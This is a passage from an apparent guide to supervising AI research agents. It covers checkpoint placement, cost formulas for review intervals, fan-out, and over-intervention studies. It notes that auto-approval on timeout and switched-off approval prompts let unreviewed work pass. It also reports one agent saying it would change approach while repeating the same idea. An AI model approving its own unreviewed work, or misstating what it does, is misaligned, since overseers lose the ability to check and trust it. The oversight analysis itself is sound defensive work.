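Liu and colleagues scripted all the interventions instead of using live reviewers. Schedules that covered the same stage were supposed to deliver the same advice there. Step-by-Step covered all 23 stages, including CoPilot's six, so it should have delivered everything CoPilot did plus seventeen approvals. It is hard to see why adding those approvals would lower the score by two points.

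Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that approvals at unimportant stages add noise without adding information. This is possible, since a language model's output depends on everything in its context, and an agent might take "approved" as a reason to leave a weak plan alone. Alternatively, the advice may have differed between Step-by-Step and CoPilot. The appendix describes Step-by-Step as mostly approvals and CoPilot as full intervention. If the Step-by-Step script sometimes approved work where CoPilot's would have given advice, the experiment compared advice with approval, and the number of checkpoints may have mattered little.

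The reviewer was a script, so tiredness cannot explain the gap. The gap might well be wider with human reviewers, since they may approve single actions more readily than whole plans, and needless corrections can spoil good work.

The results are stronger evidence for checking both before and after the experiments than for any particular number of checks. Gate-Only, Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each used three interventions, but only Gate-Only had checks both before and after the experiments. It had five papers accepted, while the others had three each. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the effects of early and late guidance in individual cases. A supervisor with little time could reasonably start with three checks, including at least one before the experiments and one after.

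### Pausing when the program is uncertain

CoPilot also included SmartPause, which stops the work when the program's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts to the reviewer, so the program pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it and continues alone where the researcher nearly always approves. According to AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide*, the adaptation takes five or more runs, and each run involves 30 to 60 minutes of human time and two to four hours of autonomous work.

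The weakness is that the program learns from approvals whether or not anyone read the work. A researcher who approves five literature screenings without reading them will be asked to review fewer in future, just like one who read all five and found nothing wrong. An agent can also be confident but wrong. The experiment cannot show how much SmartPause helped, because only CoPilot had it. In safety-critical research, it seems wise to let such a feature add pauses but never remove the fixed ones.

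According to the guide, if nobody responds, the program waits up to 24 hours by default, but the user can set it to approve its own work once the time runs out. A safety project should leave that setting off, or a checkpoint that nobody reviewed will count as a pass.

### What people decided in three long projects

Scripted advice can't show which decisions people want to keep for themselves. Three records of real projects from 2026 give some idea.

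*Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses 769 task records from the 56 people who developed a language model for research and engineering with the help of agents. Agents proposed 64.6% of the methods and parameters, but people made the final choice in 85.5% of those decisions. People also had the final say on 93.4% of goals and 81.9% of the criteria for accepting work.

The participants also recalled the most serious difficulty in each task. Of 588 difficulties, 76.0% ended with human help and 23.0% with the agent recovering alone. Most of the help was information. People added context or clarified requirements in 35.2% of cases, and diagnosed the fault or changed the method in 34.7%. They took over the work in only 0.7%. People may remember the difficulties they helped to solve better than those the agent solved alone, so the 76.0% may be too high. Still, these results suggest that a checkpoint should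 let the reviewer explain what is wrong as well as approve or refuse.

Researchers can have the final say over an agent's work without supervising it closely. Among 22 participants, the median number of actions agents took per prompt rose from 11 in early August to 28.5 four weeks later, so each decision rested on more work that the person had not seen. Many researchers also switched off approval prompts so that long runs would not stall. *Atria Dawn* concedes that convenience, rather than a deliberate decision about who should have authority, set the boundary.

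Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for about ten weeks as it tried to improve the design of an image-recognition model. The agent tested roughly a hundred hypotheses one at a time, keeping each change that raised accuracy and discarding the rest. The record lists nine human interventions, including the original brief and the decision to stop. In the other seven, people changed the agent's tools, dataset or instructions, but did not choose individual experiments.

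Two of the agent's difficulties are relevant to where to put checkpoints. After 13 hypotheses, progress nearly stopped. Only six of the next 29 attempts helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points, and the agent kept proposing similar changes. People then gave it access to the research literature and permission to change the code. The share of attempts that altered code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Several things changed at once, so access to the literature may not have caused the improvement. Much later, the agent got stuck again. It wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation on the same idea.

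The agent also had difficulty when the scale changed. It carried settings from a small dataset to a larger one, where some had the opposite effect. One technique lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on the small dataset but raised it by 0.77 points on the larger one. The agent rechecked its settings only after a person told it to. A supervisor could therefore require a review after a long string of failures and whenever the data or the scale changes.

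Suggestions made at a checkpoint can strongly influence what an agent tries. When Safdar and Saadeldin listed five example directions in the brief for the last phase, the agent tried adaptations of all five. Their evidence comes from one run of one agent, with no human researcher working on the same problem for comparison.

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed list of interventions. Some of these researchers also catalogued the failures in the 800 runs described earlier. In *MatHarness*, agents spent several weeks studying how zinc atoms move to the surface of a copper catalyst. The project took 13,679 tool calls (single operations such as running a command or editing a file) and 16 human interventions, or one for every 855 calls.

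Four of the 16 were one-time technical fixes, such as a rule against killing other people's jobs on shared machines. The system stored each fix as a reusable instruction, and none of those problems came back. The other 12 steered this particular project. They were the initial question, two changes of goal, and nine approvals at points where the work could go more than one way. For example, people approved the experiment plan and the final claims, and agreed to stop relying on a fast approximate model after accurate calculations contradicted it.

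The split helps with planning because a supervisor can expect technical fixes to take up time early on and then become rare, while steering continues. Fei and colleagues expect the time spent on fixes to approach zero over later projects. One project cannot establish that, and a new subject or computer system may need new fixes.

An AI auditor found the most important error. The draft's central claim was that one molecule has opposite effects on two copper surfaces because the surfaces have different shapes. The auditor pointed out that the two calculations also differed in how densely the molecules covered the surface. A person approved the computing time for a fairer comparison. At low coverage the molecule had the same effect on both surfaces, so the claim had to be dropped. The auditor runs after set events, including a new scientific claim, contradictory evidence, repeated failures,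 heavy spending and an attempt to end the project. A human supervisor could review the work after much the same events.

In all three projects, people concentrated on goals, methods, changes of direction and final claims, and seldom approved single actions. Those may not be the points where their attention would have caught the most errors. For instance, the nine decisions in the catalyst project are all recorded as approvals, so they provide little evidence of whether the reviewers would have stopped a bad plan.

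### The case for guidance during the work

For some research, it might be enough to check only the finished output, without earlier checkpoints. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, an online research agenda, distinguishes work towards a known destination from work in a promising direction. If the task is to make a program run twice as fast, a supervisor can measure its speed at the end. But when an agent is investigating why a model sometimes behaves oddly, there may be no test for whether the agent has gone off course, and no obvious place to stop.

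Exploratory work also branches. An agent might turn one idea into three experiments and each of those into several more, so an early error can invalidate everything built on it. The further along a branch the error shows up, the harder it is to trace to the decision that caused it. Someone also has to compare the branches and decide which to abandon. This is hard for a reviewer who sees only the final report, because the report may not mention paths the agent never tried.

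The agenda therefore favours guidance at branch points, at intervals or continuously, depending on the work. It has no experiment to support this argument, and it calls for user studies to find out which methods help. The long plateau in the architecture search is the kind of outcome it predicts. However, a supervisor who intervenes at every branch could steer an agent away from an unexpected finding that is better than the original goal. The agenda also warns that agents can influence people through the options they offer. This matters if, as at Atria Dawn, people mostly choose between methods that agents propose. To limit this influence, reviewers can write down their own next step before reading an agent's suggestions.

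### Checkpoints for the invented project

In the invented project, measuring the detector has a clear end point, but the attacker's search for lies that the detector misses does not. The researcher has two hours a day, so the larger reviews need several days.

| When | Before what happens | What the researcher checks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The builder collects answers | The written definition of a lie, where the lies will come from, and the pass marks | 2 |
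| Days 2–4 | The runner uses the dataset | A sample of the labels, the result of the overlap test, and the 200 lies told under pressure | 6 |
| Day 5 | The runner tests the full dataset | A trial on 100 answers, to see that none are missing and that the detector's scores vary | 1 |
| Day 8 | Anyone uses the 200 reserved answers | That the detector's settings and the analysis code are final | 2 |
| Days 9–10 | The committee receives the report | The main claims against the files, and any flaws admitted in the agents' notes | 4 |
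| Any day | An agent takes an irreversible step | Whether the step is necessary and whether a copy exists | From the reserve |

This leaves five hours in reserve. Some of that time will go to reviews triggered by events such as identical results in every condition, a change of dataset, or two days in which the attacker finds nothing new.

The dataset review gets the most time because every later result depends on the dataset. The review would also catch the 400 reused answers before the runner spent days on them. While the runner waits for the review, it can write its code and test it on made-up examples.

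The day-eight checkpoint protects the reserved answers, which the project can use only once. The researcher finalizes the settings before running the test, then reports the result whatever it is.

The rule about irreversible steps has no date because nobody can predict when an agent will want to overwrite a file or discard a batch of answers. The researcher has already removed the agents' permission to delete the raw data, and this rule covers any irreversible steps that restriction doesn't prevent. An agent that needs to take one asks the researcher first and works on something else until the researcher replies, even if the reply doesn't come until the next day.

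## Setting how often to check and how many agents to watch

Even with checkpoints, the four agents in the detector project work unobserved for long stretches. If an agent makes a mistake an hour after a review, the mistake stands at least until the next review, and the other agents may build on it. The right length for these stretches depends on how fast the work can go wrong, how much effort a review takes and how likely a review is to find anything. Engineers first studied this problem in people who monitored dials.

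### Reading a moving needle

*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a report for NASA, starts from a theorem in communication engineering. To reconstruct a signal that varies at up to W cycles per second, an observer must read it at least 2W times per second. For example, a needle that takes ten seconds to swing up and back needs a reading at least every five seconds. Someone who reads it every ten seconds might catch it at the top of each swing and conclude that it never moves.

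In one of their experiments, people watched six dials, the fastest of which varied 32 times as quickly as the slowest. The team filmed their eyes and counted the looks. On the fastest dial, the theorem required 1.28 looks per second, and the two people whose films the team analysed averaged about 1.16. On the slowest, one look every 25 seconds would have been enough, but they looked about every five and a half seconds. Senders and colleagues attributed the extra looks to forgetting. An observer becomes less sure of a dial both because the needle moves and because the memory of the last reading fades. A research supervisor probably also forgets the state of an agent's work, even when it has barely changed in three days.

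Most people who watch dials only need to know whether the needle has left its safe range, not to reconstruct the whole signal, so the time of the next look should depend on the last reading. The closer the needle was to the limit, the sooner the observer should look again, because it is more likely to have crossed. Senders and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this rule but did not test it. It still seems sensible for research. If early runs put the detector at 95.2%, just above the committee's minimum of 95%, the researcher has more reason to look again soon than if the runs put it at 99%.

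How much risk of a missed crossing to accept depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a miss would do. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) includes both in a procedure for finding the interval between samples that gives a supervisor the greatest payoff. The supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available. The method estimates a sample's value in advance from how much the result is likely to improve the next decision, so a sample that could not change what the supervisor does has no value.

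People don't seem to follow such a rule naturally. When Sheridan and Rouse asked people to predict a randomly varying signal, they tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were optimal. Predicting a signal is very different from reviewing research, but the result is a reason to calculate the interval between checks instead of relying on a feeling that too much time has passed.

### Calculating the interval

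Suppose an agent makes errors at random, at an average rate of r per hour, and each error costs d dollars for every hour it goes uncorrected. A reviewer checks the work every T hours, and each review costs c dollars and detects any given error with probability p.

An error is equally likely to occur at any moment between two reviews, so an average of T/2 hours pass before the next one. If the reviewer misses the error, it stands for another T hours, and then the reviewer has the same chance of finding it. Finding an error takes 1/p reviews on average, and every review after the first adds a full interval. The average time that an error stands is therefore:

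T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

Adding the cost of the reviews to the cost of the standing errors gives:

hourly cost = c/T + r d T (1/p − 1/2)

As T grows, the reviews cost less per hour and the errors cost more. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, so the best interval is:

T = √( c / (r d (1/p − 1/2)) )

For the invented project, suppose a review takes half an hour of a person's time at $100 an hour, so c is $50. Each agent makes one error every 20 hours on average, so r is 0.05. An error costs $40 for each hour it goes uncorrected. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost $22 an hour, so $40 is a little under two wasted hours of agent time. The project's figures are all guesses, including the three values of p in the table.

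| Detection probability | Best interval | How long an error stands, on average | Hourly cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 hours | 3.5 hours | $14 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 hours | 6.1 hours | $24 |
| 0.15 | 2.0 hours | 12.4 hours | $50 |

A reviewer who finds only 15% of errors has to check more than three times as often as one who finds them all, and errors still go undetected for more than three times as long.

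Improving reviews saves more than adding them. Suppose the reviewer finds 15% of errors and checks every 4.1 hours, which costs $63 an hour per agent. Checking every two hours, the best interval for this reviewer, reduces the cost to $50. Finding half of the errors while still checking every 4.1 hours reduces it to $24.

Better reviews usually take longer. The lowest possible hourly cost is 2√(c r d (1/p − 1/2)), so it stays the same if c rises by the same factor as (1/p − 1/2) falls. Raising detection from 15% to 50% reduces (1/p − 1/2) from 6.17 to 1.5, so the better review is worth having if it takes less than about four times as long. A two-hour review that finds half of the errors, done every eight hours, costs about the same as a half-hour review that finds 15%, done every two hours. If the reviewer can find half of the errors in one hour by rerunning a key result instead of reading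 the summary, the longer review is clearly better.

### How accurate the estimates need to be

Nobody knows r, d or p precisely at the start of a project, but the cost changes slowly near the best interval. At p = 0.5, checking every two hours costs $31 an hour and checking every eight hours costs $30, compared with $24 at the best interval. The best interval varies with the inverse square root of the error rate, so a researcher who underestimates that rate by a factor of four chooses an interval twice as long as it should be, which raises the cost to 25% above the minimum for the true error rate.

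The researcher can improve the estimates as the project goes on. One way to estimate p, the detection probability, is to have two people review the same work separately. If the first finds ten errors and the second finds eight, with four in common, then the first found half of the errors the second found, which suggests that p is about 0.5. The work would then contain about 20 errors, of which the two reviewers found 14. If both people tend to miss the same kinds of error, the estimate of p is too high and the estimated total is too low.

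Reviewers also raise false alarms, and the cost of a review should include the cost of investigating them. *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*, by Singh and Khanday, derives almost the same interval formula from a model that A. J. Duncan published in 1956 for factories. In that setting, a worker takes a few items from a production line at regular intervals to check whether a machine has drifted out of adjustment. The paper's formula replaces c with the cost of taking a sample plus the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the cost of investigating it. If one review in five of an agent's work raises a false alarm that takes an hour to dismiss, the cost of a review rises from $50 to $70. At p = 0.5, the best interval lengthens from 4.1 to 4.8 hours.

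### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula suits a factory better than it suits research. A machine that has drifted keeps making bad parts at a steady rate until someone adjusts it. Each sample contains new parts, so a worker who misses the problem by chance in one sample may catch it in the next.

A person who reviews the same files twice may not have a fresh chance of catching what they missed the first time. Suppose that a reviewer always recognises half of an agent's errors and never recognises the other half. The detection probability on the first review is still 0.5, so the formula still gives an interval of 4.1 hours. But over a ten-day project, one agent makes about twelve errors, and about six of them remain until the end, however often the reviewer checks. Those six cost nearly $29,000, while the formula predicts a loss of about $2,900 from all twelve. In the invented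 project, a reviewer who approves single commands would keep missing the 400 reused answers in the same way, because no single command looks wrong. When misses repeat, the remedy is to change the reviewer or the method of review, since shortening the interval does almost nothing.

Detection may also get worse as reviews become more frequent, because people tire or begin to expect that nothing is wrong. Suppose halving the interval from 4.1 hours reduces p from 0.5 to 0.3. Reviews then cost twice as much per hour, but the hourly loss from errors falls only from $12.20 to $11.60, so the total hourly cost rises from $24 to $36. A researcher who applies the formula with a fixed p would find more remaining errors than expected and be tempted to check even more often.

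Errors may also cluster, for example after a change of dataset. The formula's average is still right then, but a fixed interval is no longer the best plan because it schedules too many reviews when errors are rare and too few when they are frequent.

The formula's most serious limit is that it does not cover losses that nobody can undo. It assumes that a loss grows hour by hour until someone finds the error. If an agent deletes the only copy of the raw answers, the whole loss comes at once, and a review ten minutes later is no better than one ten days later. The project's rules on permissions and irreversible steps have to prevent these losses. Many errors in safety-critical research fall between these two cases. A mislabelled answer does a little more harm with every run that uses it, and then much more if the release committee relies on it.

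Even when every assumption holds, the optimal interval leaves errors in the work. At p = 0.5, each agent's work contains an average of 0.2 undiscovered errors just after a review, or 0.8 across the four agents. If the project ended there, the committee would quite probably receive a report containing an error. Regular reviews limit wasted work during the project but don't show that the final result is sound, so the researcher should keep the hours set aside for checking the main claims at the end, even if those reviews have gone well.

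### Neglect time and fan-out

So far the calculation has covered one agent at a time. Researchers who study how people control robots have a way to estimate how many one person can handle. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best performance. While one robot runs unattended, the person can attend to others. The number that one person can manage, called fan-out, is:

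fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run unattended for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, a person can attend to three others while it runs, so they can manage four in total. A stricter threshold for acceptable work shortens the time a robot can be left alone (its neglect time), so the person can manage fewer robots.

For research agents, the interval from the cost formula can be used as the sum of neglect time and interaction time. If a reviewer starts a half-hour review of each agent every 4.1 hours, each agent works unwatched for about 3.6 hours, and the fan-out, the number of agents one reviewer can supervise, is about eight. If reviews start every two hours, the fan-out is four.

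Neglect time is hard to measure for a research agent. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is easy to measure. They also point out that a robot can move quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end, so its current speed can be a misleading measure of progress. Research agents are more like this second robot. An agent testing the detector on a faulty dataset works as fast as one with a good dataset, and may produce more encouraging results.

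A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so a person can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time if someone describes its world and its goal in formal logic. Writing the description might take more effort than the robot saves. Similarly, a supervisor who spends a day writing a detailed brief so that an agent can run unattended for another day might not save any effort. Measured neglect time also depends partly on the person, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

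Interaction time is difficult to observe because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out directly by giving someone more robots than they can handle, counting at intervals how many are working effectively, and averaging the counts. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then use the fan-out equation to calculate the interaction effort. A supervisor could try the same with agents, but someone would have to check afterwards which ones had been doing useful work.

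The simple formula applies to identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the others. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes for the runner, 45 minutes for the attacker, and an hour each for the builder and the analyst. Reviewing the attacker, builder and analyst takes two and three quarter hours. If the runner can safely work alone for only two hours, one person can't supervise this team, even if the other agents could run all day. The researcher could shorten the other reviews or add an automatic test that makes it safe to leave the runner alone for longer.

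The independence condition is more of a problem. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent only if no robot's performance depends on another's and none can do another's job. In the invented project, the runner uses the builder's dataset and the analyst uses the runner's results. An error by the builder reduces the value of all three agents' work, so the researcher should count the whole loss in the builder's d.

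### Agents that wait

Fan-out describes an ideal supervisor who notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it for the time that unmanned aircraft spend waiting for their operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Senders and colleagues had already compared unread dials to a queue, in which each dial waits for an observer who can attend to only one at a time.

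Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays with twelve people, nine of whom had flown as pilots. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on missions against air defences in two sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with thirteen. Three people used each of the four versions of the planning software. The simplest displayed the schedule as a table of text. Another drew it as a timeline, and a third added suggestions for relieving busy periods. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

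Problems that the operators had not noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including all the delays reduced the estimated number of aircraft one person could control by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest reduction, 36%, was with the most automated version. Its operators no longer armed and fired the weapons by hand, but they still had to judge whether each strike was appropriate and replan routes.

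Extra advice did not always help. In the busier session, people who received suggestions became absorbed in improving the schedule, lost track of their four aircraft, and could not control them effectively. A dashboard that recommends which agent to look at next might have a similar effect on a research supervisor. However, Cummings and Mitchell had only three people using each version, and they advise caution in applying their results elsewhere.

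Their percentages should not be applied directly to research agents. Problems in the simulation needed attention within minutes, while research errors may stand for hours. The interval formula also already includes the time an error stands unnoticed, but not the time an agent waits because the reviewer is busy. If each agent waits half an hour per cycle, the fan-out at the 4.1-hour interval falls from about eight to 4.6.

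A supervisor also needs some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The table below applies this limit to half-hour reviews, for a reviewer who is on duty whenever the agents are running.

| Interval | Share of the reviewer's time with four agents | Most agents within the 70% limit |
|---|---|---|
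| 7.1 hours | 28% | 9 |
| 4.1 hours | 49% | 5 |
| 2.0 hours | 99% | 2 |

With four agents, checking every 4.1 hours takes about half of one reviewer's time, and checking every two hours takes nearly all of it. A reviewer who finds little in each review most needs to check often, but would then have almost no time to investigate anything. That reviewer should supervise two agents or find a better way to review four. The 70% limit is based on people controlling vehicles, so it is only a starting point for supervising research.

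### Two hours a day

Reviewing four agents every 4.1 hours around the clock would take almost twelve hours a day, but the researcher in the invented project has only two. That is enough for one half-hour review of each agent per day. At p = 0.5, reviewing this rarely raises the hourly cost per agent from $24 to $74, which adds nearly $4,800 a day across the four agents. If the guesses about r and d are even roughly right, it would be cheaper to pay for more reviewers.

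Automatic tests reduce the problem by catching errors before a person has to look for them. If tests catch four out of five errors almost immediately, the reviewer is left with 0.01 errors per hour, and the best interval lengthens to 9.1 hours. Reviewing four agents then takes about five hours a day, which is still too much. The researcher could fit the reviewing into two hours a day by running one agent at a time, or by running all four for only eight hours a day, but the project would then take longer or accomplish less.

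The other option is to stop errors from spreading while nobody is checking. The checkpoints already in the plan do this. For instance, the runner can't use the dataset until the researcher has reviewed it. These checkpoints are therefore a better use of fifteen of the twenty hours than short regular reviews.

The remaining five hours would be enough for ten half-hour reviews if nothing more urgent came up. To minimize total loss, the researcher should give each agent a number of reviews proportional to the square root of its r d (1/p − 1/2). If the builder's errors cause four times as much loss per hour as the other agents' errors, and the agents are otherwise similar, the builder should get twice as many reviews as each of the others, which makes four for the builder and two for each other agent.

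## What intervening too often costs

The interval formula accounts for the reviewer's time and any false alarms. It leaves out the time lost if the agent has to stop for the review, and the damage done if the reviewer responds with a change that makes the work worse. These two problems need different remedies, because a second reviewer would shorten the wait but could make just as many bad corrections as the first.

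### Agents that wait for an answer

The researcher in the invented project is available for two hours a day. An agent that stops at a random hour to ask for approval therefore waits about ten hours on average, and with six requests it would spend 60 of its 240 hours waiting. If the builder is waiting, the runner and the analyst may soon have nothing to do either.

The best interval between reviews is also longer when agents have to wait for a reviewer. Suppose an hour of an agent's time is worth $22, which is what Anthropic's agents cost to run. A ten-hour wait then adds $220 to the $50 cost of a half-hour review. If the reviewer finds half of the errors, the best interval increases from 4.1 hours to 9.5 hours.

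Apart from the checkpoints and the rule on irreversible steps, reviews don't have to interrupt the agents. The researcher can read yesterday's files while the agents keep working, and the agents can save minor questions for the daily two hours. Many researchers at Atria Dawn switched off approval prompts, which removes the check as well as the wait.

### Deming's funnel

A correction can do harm even when the supervisor has read the results carefully. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who taught manufacturers about quality, demonstrated this with a funnel and a marble. In the Deming Institute's description, someone drops the marble through the funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get it to stop as close as possible to a target. The marble rolls a little differently each time.

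Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes Deming's rules for positioning a funnel that drops marbles towards a target. The best rule for a stable process is to aim the funnel at the target and leave it there. Another rule is to move the funnel after every drop by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction. If the marble stops three centimetres to the right, the funnel moves three centimetres left. This doubles the variance compared with leaving the funnel alone, though it seems reasonable.

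To see why, let a be the point where the funnel aims, measured from the target, and let e be the random roll, which averages zero and has variance σ². The first marble stops at:

z₁ = a₁ + e₁

The person then moves the funnel by −z₁, so the new aim is:

a₂ = a₁ − z₁ = a₁ − (a₁ + e₁) = −e₁

The next marble stops at:

z₂ = a₂ + e₂ = e₂ − e₁

The correction offsets the whole miss as if it were an error of aim, when all of it was chance. Where each marble lands then depends on the previous roll as well as its own. The two rolls are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ² at every drop after the first, compared with σ² for a fixed funnel on target. That raises the standard deviation by about 41%.

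A researcher can do the same to an agent's experiment. The invented detector flags answers that score above a threshold. Suppose the researcher wants it to flag 95% of lies, and the runner tests it on 400 new practice lies at a time. Even if the threshold is already right, the share of lies flagged will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. The table compares leaving the threshold alone with adjusting it, using the same chance variation over six runs. In the last column, the researcher has the runner move the threshold after each run to cancel that run's deviation from 95%.

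| Run | Effect of chance | Result with a fixed threshold | Result with a threshold changed after every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 4 | +1.5 | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| 5 | +0.5 | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| 6 | −1.0 | 94.0% | 93.5% |

The squared deviations from 95% add up to 5.75 with the fixed threshold and 12.5 with the changing one. After the lucky fourth run, the researcher also raises the threshold so far that the detector would flag only 93.5% of lies in the long run. If the settings became final at that point, the project would test a worse detector than it started with.

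Correcting does make sense if the threshold is wrong by enough. If it is off by b points, leaving it alone gives an average squared error of b² + σ² on the next run, while correcting it by the last deviation gives 2σ². A correction based on one run therefore helps only if b is larger than σ, which is 1.1 points here. A correction based on the average of four runs helps if b is larger than about 0.55 points. Smaller corrections are safer. Moving the threshold by a fifth of each deviation raises the variance by only 11%, but about half of any real offset would remain after three runs.

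Deming also considered setting the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. The builder would do the same if it labelled each batch of answers to match the previous batch, without going back to the written definition of a lie. The deviations accumulate, so by the ninth batch the standard deviation is three times that of a single batch.

The funnel simplifies research. A researcher who changes an agent's method can't know in advance how far the change will move the result, and often wants the highest score rather than a fixed target. But chance still misleads anyone who reacts to single results. Tava Olsen's *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* pairs the funnel with another of Deming's demonstrations, in which managers judge workers by how many red beads they happen to scoop out of a box. Similarly, suppose one of the attacker's methods gets 13% of lies past the detector and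 another gets 10%. If the researcher tests each method on 100 lies, the worse one scores higher more than one time in five. With 400 lies each, this happens about one time in twelve.

### Telling noise from a real change

A control chart helps a supervisor decide when to react to a result. Western Electric, the American telephone manufacturer, taught its engineers to start from the hypothesis that a process is stable, with only natural fluctuations, and to test it by plotting the results in order. The chart has a control limit on either side of the average, usually three standard deviations away. For the detector's threshold, the limits are about 91.7% and 98.3%. Every result in the table falls between them, so none of the six runs was a reason to change the threshold.

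If results follow a normal distribution, a stable process crosses a three-deviation limit about once in 370 runs. Such a wide limit causes few false alarms, but it also lets small changes go unnoticed for a long time. If the detector's true rate fell to 93.9%, each run would have about a 3% chance of crossing the lower limit, so the researcher might wait 30 runs for a warning. Watching for patterns also helps. Eight runs in a row below 95% would happen by chance only once in 256 sets of eight.

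To set the limits, the supervisor needs to know how much results vary when the method stays the same. The agent can measure this by repeating one experiment with different random seeds. If five training runs score 71, 74, 70, 73 and 72, the average is 72 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, which puts the limits near 67 and 77. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but it is enough to show that a score of 69 after a change of method is weak evidence against the change. A researcher who alters the method after every run never gets this estimate. Limits calculated from the results with the changing threshold would also be 41% too wide, which could hide a real fall.

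A result outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause before changing anything. The Deming Institute uses the word "tampering" for changing a process without first studying why it varies. In safety-critical research, a missed fall may do far more damage than an hour of unnecessary investigation, so limits of two standard deviations may be better. They would produce a false alarm about once in 22 runs, which does little harm if the researcher responds by reading the logs rather than changing the settings.

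Control limits can't show whether an experiment measures the right thing. The 400 answers the builder reused would raise every result by a similar amount, so the chart would show no unusual variation.

### Operators who re-planned too often

People who supervise automation seem to intervene more than is useful. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied operators who each directed a team of simulated vehicles with the help of an automated planner. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes the set-up more fully. Each of 31 people supervised three aircraft and one boat, which searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The planner divided up the work, but the operator had to approve each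 new plan and could change it or add searches.

A green light and a sound signaled to the operator that a better plan was ready. These prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and each operator did a ten-minute session at each interval, in random order. The planner could produce a new plan about every ten seconds, so the experimenters held plans back until the next prompt was due. Operators could also re-plan whenever they liked.

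Operators who ignored the prompts and re-planned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and lowered the performance of the whole system of vehicles.

Only nine of the 31 consistently re-planned when prompted, and they did significantly better than the other 22. They changed about 30% of the plans. To measure what their judgement added, Cummings and colleagues had one person run 27 sessions accepting every plan and never adding a search. At every prompting rate, the nine found over 20% more targets than this person, and up to 50% more. Their changes helped with deciding where to look, which takes judgement, but made no measurable difference to tracking targets or destroying hostile ones, which depend on fast calculation.

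These comparisons have weaknesses. The experimenters sorted people into groups after seeing how they behaved, and the nine had more video game experience than average and no military experience. The nine may simply have been better operators who would have done well under any schedule. They performed worse with prompts every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds, but the test across all three prompt rates found no significant effect.

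The simulation's design also caused part of the harm. The vehicles searched for new targets in their spare time, and newly created tasks waited for the next re-plan, so longer intervals between re-plans left more time for searching. Research agents instead lose time to changes of plan because each new method takes time to set up. If setting up takes two hours and the supervisor changes the method every six, the agent spends a third of its time setting up. With one change a day, it spends a twelfth.

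Some operators had a good reason to keep intervening. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a thesis that followed from this experiment, describes about 35% of the participants as frustrated with the planner. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". They had no way to tell the planner what they wanted, so they could only correct its plans one at a time. Someone supervising a research agent can rewrite the brief, and by the third similar disagreement that is usually better than making another correction.

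In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let 29 people choose how often they were prompted. People could set a dial to any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, in which the dial started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. People used the dial in 62% of sessions but tended to stay near the starting value. Their average setting was 65 seconds when the dial started at 30, and 102 seconds when it started at 120.

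People found the fewest targets when the dial started at 30 seconds. But the average time between actual re-plans did not differ significantly across the three starting values, so the number of re-plans probably doesn't explain why they found fewer. The prompts may have pulled people away from other tasks, though the experiment can't confirm this. The dial let people even out their workload, but it did not improve overall performance. Clare and colleagues also found that people generally couldn't wait the full 120 seconds between re-plans, possibly because they were bored.

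The effect of the starting value matters for anyone who accepts an agent's default settings. If the agent pauses for approval every few minutes by default, the supervisor may keep that interval without ever deciding that it suits the project.

None of these intervals applies to AI agents, but the general pattern has some support. In the seven-schedule comparison, approving every stage scored lower than targeted interventions. Anthropic's preliminary finding on prescribed workflows also supports the pattern.

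### Scientists with longer reviews

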